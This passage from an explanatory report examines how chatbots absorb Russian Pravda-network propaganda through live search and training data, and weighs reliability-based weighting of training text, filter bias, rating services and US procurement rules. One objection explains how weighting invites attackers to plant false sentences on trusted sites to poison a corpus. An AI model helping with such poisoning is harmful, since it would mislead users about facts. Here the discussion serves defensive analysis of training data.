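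Chatbots' links to Pravda articles show that the network reaches them through live search. Better-known propaganda outlets also reach chatbots this way. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to Russian state media sanctioned by the EU.

Exposure through training is likely but harder to confirm. Pravda material could enter training data through Wikipedia as well as Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, about 79% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. A link alone adds little more than a web address to the training data, but the sentence it supports may repeat a false claim.

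The audits show that chatbots can give false answers when live search turns up propaganda, especially on obscure topics. Nobody has shown that training on Pravda articles changed what a released model treats as true. Researchers could test for this by turning off web search in an open model with recent training data and asking it neutral questions about false claims that the network spread before the model's training cutoff. A false answer could still come from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, or from guessing. A better test would be to train two small models on the same corpus, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and compare their answers.

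## Weighting training text by source, and who defines reliability

Developers can limit the influence of unreliable pages, such as the Pravda network's, instead of relying on a model to discount them. They can remove documents, repeat the ones they trust, give some documents more weight in the loss, or attach labels that identify each source. They already remove and repeat documents routinely, but mostly to favor text that seems well written or educational. To favor accurate sources, someone would have to decide which ones are accurate, and there is no agreement on who should decide.

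### How a weight changes what a model learns

Ordinary training counts every document equally. Weighted training minimizes

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ wᵢ

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the model's loss on document *i* when its parameters are θ, and wᵢ is the weight the developer gives that document. A weight of 0 amounts to removing the document, and a weight of 3 has much the same effect as including three copies. Labels leave all the weights at 1 and give the model information that it may or may not use. Earlier studies found that web addresses can speed up pretraining, but did not test whether they make a model believe some sites more than others.

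In the bridge example, ten archive-based documents give the right year, 1934, and 90 travel pages give 1931. Suppose the developer gives each archive-based document a weight of *w*, and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. If the model assigns 1934 a probability of *p*, its total loss on the date is

−10*w* log *p* − 90 log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = 10*w* / (10*w* + 90).

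| Weight of each archive-based document | Probability the model learns for 1934 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 69% |

Doubling the weight of the accurate documents still leaves the wrong year far more probable. Removing copies would help much more. If the developer kept only one of the 90 travel pages, ten of the remaining 11 documents would give 1934, and the model would learn a probability of 91% for that year without any reweighting. But deduplication normally removes only documents with identical or nearly identical text. If each travel site had written its own sentence around the wrong date, deduplication would keep all 90 pages.

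The formula describes the result training would produce if it reached the lowest possible loss. Individual steps are less predictable because adaptive optimizers rescale each one, so tripling a document's weight doesn't triple its effect. A weight also applies to the whole document, including its style, subject and mistakes. If travel pages have a recognizable style, the model can learn to continue them with 1931 whatever the weights are. The weights then mainly affect how it answers questions that contain no hint of a source.

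### What current corpora favor

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in building a corpus. Developers collect text, remove malformed and duplicate documents, discard those that seem low in quality, and assign each source a sampling weight, which determines how often its text appears in training. For English text, developers most often chose these weights by hand, based on their intuitions about quality.

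The researchers compared hand-chosen weights with a method that spreads training as evenly as possible across sources without repeating any of them. Models with eight billion parameters averaged 65.9% on a set of benchmarks with the hand-chosen weights and 67.1% with the even spread. This small difference does not support the idea that developers can tell by intuition which sources deserve more weight.

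The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes in unusual detail how Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, filtered and weighted its training text. Removing near-duplicates cut the English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, simple rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and an automatic quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to about twice. Across the whole corpus, it trained the model on code an average of 2.3 times, scientific and technical text 2.1 times, English web pages 1.5 times, and web pages in other languages 0.7 times. A scientific document therefore had about three times the weight of a web page in French or Hindi.

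Reflection also found that standard filters, which use surface features such as average word length and how often words repeat, work badly on technical text. They would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens from the web pages about mathematics, code and science that Reflection kept. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the corpus. Reflection avoided the loss by sorting pages by subject and writing separate rules for each subject. A routine cleaning step can greatly change what a model learns about a subject, even if nobody intended it as a judgment on the sources.

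Quality classifiers also disagree with one another. Reflection tested three on a small set of pages that people had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, including some chosen to be tricky. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the widely used FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.52, DCLM scored 0.65, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. Reflection's main test measured how much computing power a model needed to predict held-out text after training on the pages each classifier favored. None of these tests checked whether a page's claims were true, although accuracy may have influenced the labels a language model gave to the examples for Reflection's classifier.

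Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, examined what FineWeb-Edu and DCLM select. FineWeb-Edu imitates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is, and DCLM selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Selecting pages with FineWeb-Edu raised a one-billion-parameter model's average on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. When the researchers copied only FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, and chose pages at random within each category, they kept 84% of the gain.

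Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit thus came from favoring certain kinds of page, such as academic writing about science, rather than from finding the better of two pages on the same subject. The mix of pages accounted for only 35% of DCLM's gain. The best mix also depended on the benchmark. For academic knowledge, it contained much more science and technology, while for common sense it contained more pages about home life, hobbies and fashion. Wettig and colleagues note that their categories do not capture factual errors. A filter that mainly selects subjects does not help identify which page about the bridge has the right year.

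### Whose writing passes the filter

Quality filters can favor some groups of writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter is a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. It gives new pages a high score if they resemble the first group. The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could match with information about each school and its neighborhood.

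Articles tended to score higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small. The average score rose by about one percentage point for each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount for each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, these characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher in a comparison without controls. Subject mattered more than any of these, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

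Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on about 17,600 news articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated either high or low in factual accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. With so many articles, the test should have detected even a fairly small difference. The result makes sense because the filter responds to style and subject, and an unreliable outlet can cover politics in the same style as a reliable one.

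The filter dates from 2020. Newer classifiers work differently, but they also learn from examples that somebody has judged to be good. The researchers argue that every choice of examples favors some people's language over others', and that developers should at least document and justify the choice.

### Reliability scores for websites

Some researchers have tried to score reliability directly. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to rate web text from 0.1 to 1.0. They meant it for people reading the web, but a developer could use similar scores as training weights. They began with three organizations' ratings of news outlets, which they combined as

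base score = 0.4 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

The numbers 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 reflect the researchers' own view of each rater's coverage and rigor.

Most statements had base scores between 0.8 and 1.0, so the researchers needed examples of less reliable text. They generated fake articles and damaged existing text in eight ways. They used language models to estimate what share of the original information could be recovered from the damaged text, then multiplied the base score by that share. Changing or deleting the numbers in a text halved its score. Replacing words with their opposites multiplied it by 0.4, while repeating some words multiplied it by 0.95.

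The model was fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.10 on 500 recent news articles, but the scores it learned to predict measure an outlet's reputation and the damage to a text, not whether a particular claim is true. If someone reverses the meaning of a statement from an outlet with a base score of 0.9 by changing "is" to "is not", the statement still gets 0.36. An accurate statement from an outlet with a base score of 0.3 gets 0.3. A false story from the first outlet would keep its 0.9 as long as nobody had damaged its text.

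Scores like these are useful for roughly weighting large numbers of pages from unfamiliar sites. They would be a poor way to decide between two specific claims, and any bias in the original ratings would carry over to every page the model scored.

### The case for weighting by reliability

Weighting every document equally is not neutral, because it gives the most influence to the publishers that publish the most or that other sites copy most often. A developer who declines to judge sources gives a page from the Pravda network as much weight as a page from a careful reference publisher. Developers already give some text several times the weight of other text, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, so weighting by reliability would change how they choose those weights.

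Models don't seem to discount unreliable sources well by themselves. In fine-tuning, attributing a false claim to a famous institution made models no more likely to adopt it, and models trained on errors that follow a consistent rule showed little or no preference for the truth. Developers are in a better position to discount bad sources because they can use information from outside the corpus, such as published corrections or an outlet's record on claims that experts have checked.

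There is also a principled way to choose the weights. Suppose a question has two possible answers and sources make their mistakes independently. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right with probability *r* multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by *r*/(1 − *r*). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each source in effect casts a vote of size

*w* = log(*r* / (1 − *r*))

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because its answer carries no information. The weight is 0.41 for a source that is right 60% of the time, 2.20 at 90%, and 4.60 at 99%. One document from a 90% source therefore counts as much as about 5.4 documents from 60% sources.

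With these weights, a model that minimizes the weighted loss favors the same answer as Bayes' rule but learns a different probability for it. When one source that is 90% reliable contradicts three that are 60% reliable, the model gives the better source's answer a probability of 64%, while Bayes' rule gives it 73%. A developer would also have to deal with copied text before using these weights.

### Objections to weighting

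Reliable outlets make mistakes too, and weighting makes those mistakes count for more. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time contradicts one that is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. The better source will be right in about 93% of such disagreements. Favoring it prevents far more errors than it introduces, but in the other 7% of cases, training gives the wrong answer more weight. The tag experiment suggests that models readily learn such errors.

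A single score per source also hides differences between subjects. A website might be right about sports 95% of the time and about medicine 55% of the time, with four sports claims for every medical one. It would be right 87% of the time overall, which corresponds to a weight of 1.90. Its medical claims should have a weight of 0.20, so the single score weights them more than nine times too heavily. Separate scores for each subject would fix this, but they require far more checking, and most sites have published too little on most subjects for anyone to estimate those scores well.

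Weighting can also reduce the influence of people who are right before others agree with them. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A corpus from 1930, weighted by the reputation of its sources among geologists, would have given Wegener's side very little influence. Supporters of weighting can reply that most dissent from expert opinion turns out to be wrong, and that a model trained in 1930 should have reported the evidence available then. The objection is much stronger against removing documents than against giving them less weight, because a model trained on a minority view can describe it and perhaps reconsider it when new evidence appears.

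Weights also give people a reason to imitate or infiltrate trusted sources. If text from a respected site counts five times as much as other text, a false sentence planted there counts as much as five planted elsewhere. Basing the weights on recorded web addresses would stop most imitators, but not outsiders who add comments or edits to a trusted site. Developers could reduce the risk by giving sections open to outsiders a separate, lower weight and by not publishing the exact weights, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or bias in the weights.

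The last objection is that a model that never sees false claims may be worse at recognizing them. The evidence is indirect, and some small models trained only on truthful text still learned to separate true contexts from false ones.

According to Parmar and colleagues, earlier attempts to filter out toxic text made models less accurate. They suggest that this was because the filters also removed well-written news articles about war, protests and other sensitive subjects. Strict filtering for false claims could similarly remove fact-checks and histories of propaganda, which repeat false claims to explain them. Labeling text instead of removing it avoids this problem, but models can learn false claims despite attached warnings.

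### Who could decide

Developers currently decide which sources count as reliable. They can test how a change in source weights affects a finished model, and they can correct a mistake in the next version. But Parmar and colleagues point out that most leading developers don't disclose how they build their corpora. An outsider who suspects that a publisher has a low weight can't tell whether the reason is its error rate, the cost of a license or a business dispute.

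Professional raters usually publish their criteria and can explain a score to the outlet they rated. Their main limitation is scale, because they concentrate on news, while Reflection began with 245 billion web pages, most of them presumably from sites no rater has examined. Raters that sell reliability data to AI developers also have an interest in persuading developers that they need it.

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia also grade sources. They maintain a public list of those they have often argued about, graded from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". They settle the grades by open discussion, and some outlets have different grades for different subjects, which partly answers the objection to single scores. These judgments can differ sharply from those built into training corpora. Wikipedia's editors have generally rejected the British *Daily Mail* as a source since 2017,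 yet its website was the ninth-largest in the collection of popular web pages that Gururangan's team used as an example of good text.

Anyone can take part in Wikipedia's process, but those who do are not typical of its readers. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that its editors are disproportionately male and urban, that an Anglo-American perspective dominates its coverage, and that a fairly small number of people write most of it. The source list also has a narrower purpose, deciding what an encyclopedia article may cite. A tabloid that editors reject as evidence may still be useful for teaching a model how people write about soccer.

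A model could also estimate reliability from agreement among sources, with no outside judge. This method could cover every site in the corpus and rate each one separately by subject. But it would reward agreement rather than accuracy, so it would favor the travel sites in the bridge example. A sensible compromise would be to judge each source's other claims by its record on a set of facts that people have checked. People would still have to decide who chooses those facts, but a public list of facts is easier to debate than billions of separate weights.

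### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard rates news sites for advertisers and AI developers. Republicans have criticized the company for years, and many consider its ratings biased against conservative outlets.

Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), a commentary that sides with NewsGuard, covers the company's lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The conflict followed a complaint by Newsmax, a conservative news outlet, about its rating. NewsGuard objects to the FTC's investigation of it and to conditions the agency placed on an advertising industry merger. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that judges at a hearing in the federal appeals court in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm these measures had caused.

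Techdirt argues that a reliability rating is an opinion protected by the First Amendment. On this view, an outlet that dislikes its rating can publish a reply, but the government should not punish the rater. Critics can answer that a rating has more power than an ordinary opinion when large companies act on it automatically. If most advertisers used the same list, a low score could cost an outlet much of its income, and if most AI developers used it, the outlet's reporting could have little influence on what models treat as true.

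Both arguments have some merit, and they don't directly contradict each other. The concern about power is a reason for developers to combine several raters, publish which ones they use and give outlets a way to appeal. It doesn't clearly justify a government agency acting against one rater, since that could make other raters reluctant to give low scores to outlets with powerful allies.

### The US order on government-bought AI

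The US government has used its power as a buyer to set rules about what models should treat as true. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

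The administration argues that ideological goals have already made AI less accurate. Its main example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A government that relies on a model's answers has good reason to object to errors like this. The order applies only to what the government buys and leaves vendors free to choose their own methods. They can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing, for instance, the system prompt or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters where feasible.

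The order has no rule for how developers select or weight training text, and it does not define "reliable information". It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, but it names no dogma associated with the political right. A developer who gave less weight to low-rated news sites could present this as truth-seeking, an official who distrusted the rater could call it a partisan judgment, and the order provides no test for deciding between them.

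The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to satisfy the government's own definitions of truth and neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), and MeriTalk reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare* that month, objected that OMB's instructions let vendors evaluate themselves and provide little scrutiny of existing contracts. Officials could use a vague rule to pressure a company they dislike, and weak checks could let a company they favor pass without real testing.

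The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, then drafted a standard contract clause based on the two principles, and later narrowed it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version that GSA issued around the start of October dropped most of the references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

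In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) reports reactions to the change. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed it and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but warned that people disagree about what counts as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the shorter clause less open to political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

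The Defense Department took a firmer line in a memo dated October 20, 2026, which told its purchasing officials that compliance with the order and OMB's instructions is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It also gave them sample contract language to adapt to the risk of each purchase. Before buying a language model, officials must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether the model complies, though the guidance acknowledges that a reseller may have much less of this information than the original developer. None of these documents explains how to judge a corpus, and a developer's choice of sources may be difficult to detect from a model's answers alone.

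### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. To test whether a rating service is biased, fact-checkers could check a random sample of claims from many outlets without knowing which outlet made each claim. If conservative outlets got lower ratings than liberal outlets with the same error rate, the service's critics would have a strong case. Researchers could also train matching models on the same text with and without reliability weights, and count how many false claims each model treats as true. The same design could test whether removing falsehoods from the training text makes a model worse at spotting new ones.

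Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same error rates. Suppose 2% of one outlet's claims are wrong, including several about vaccine safety, while 6% of another's are wrong, but nearly all of those are sports results. Many people would consider the first outlet less reliable despite its lower error rate, because its errors could hurt someone. No measurement can determine how many wrong scores are as bad as one false claim about a vaccine, or how many false theories a corpus should include to keep one that may turn out to be right.

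Disputes about neutrality usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Researchers can measure whether a model gives two political positions equal space or equally friendly descriptions, and how closely its answers follow expert opinion. When experts overwhelmingly favor one position, a model can't treat both positions equally and reflect the balance of expert opinion, so someone has to choose which standard counts as neutral. People may also object to who makes that choice. Someone who thinks a government should never rank news outlets has a reason to oppose an official list even if every grade on it is accurate.
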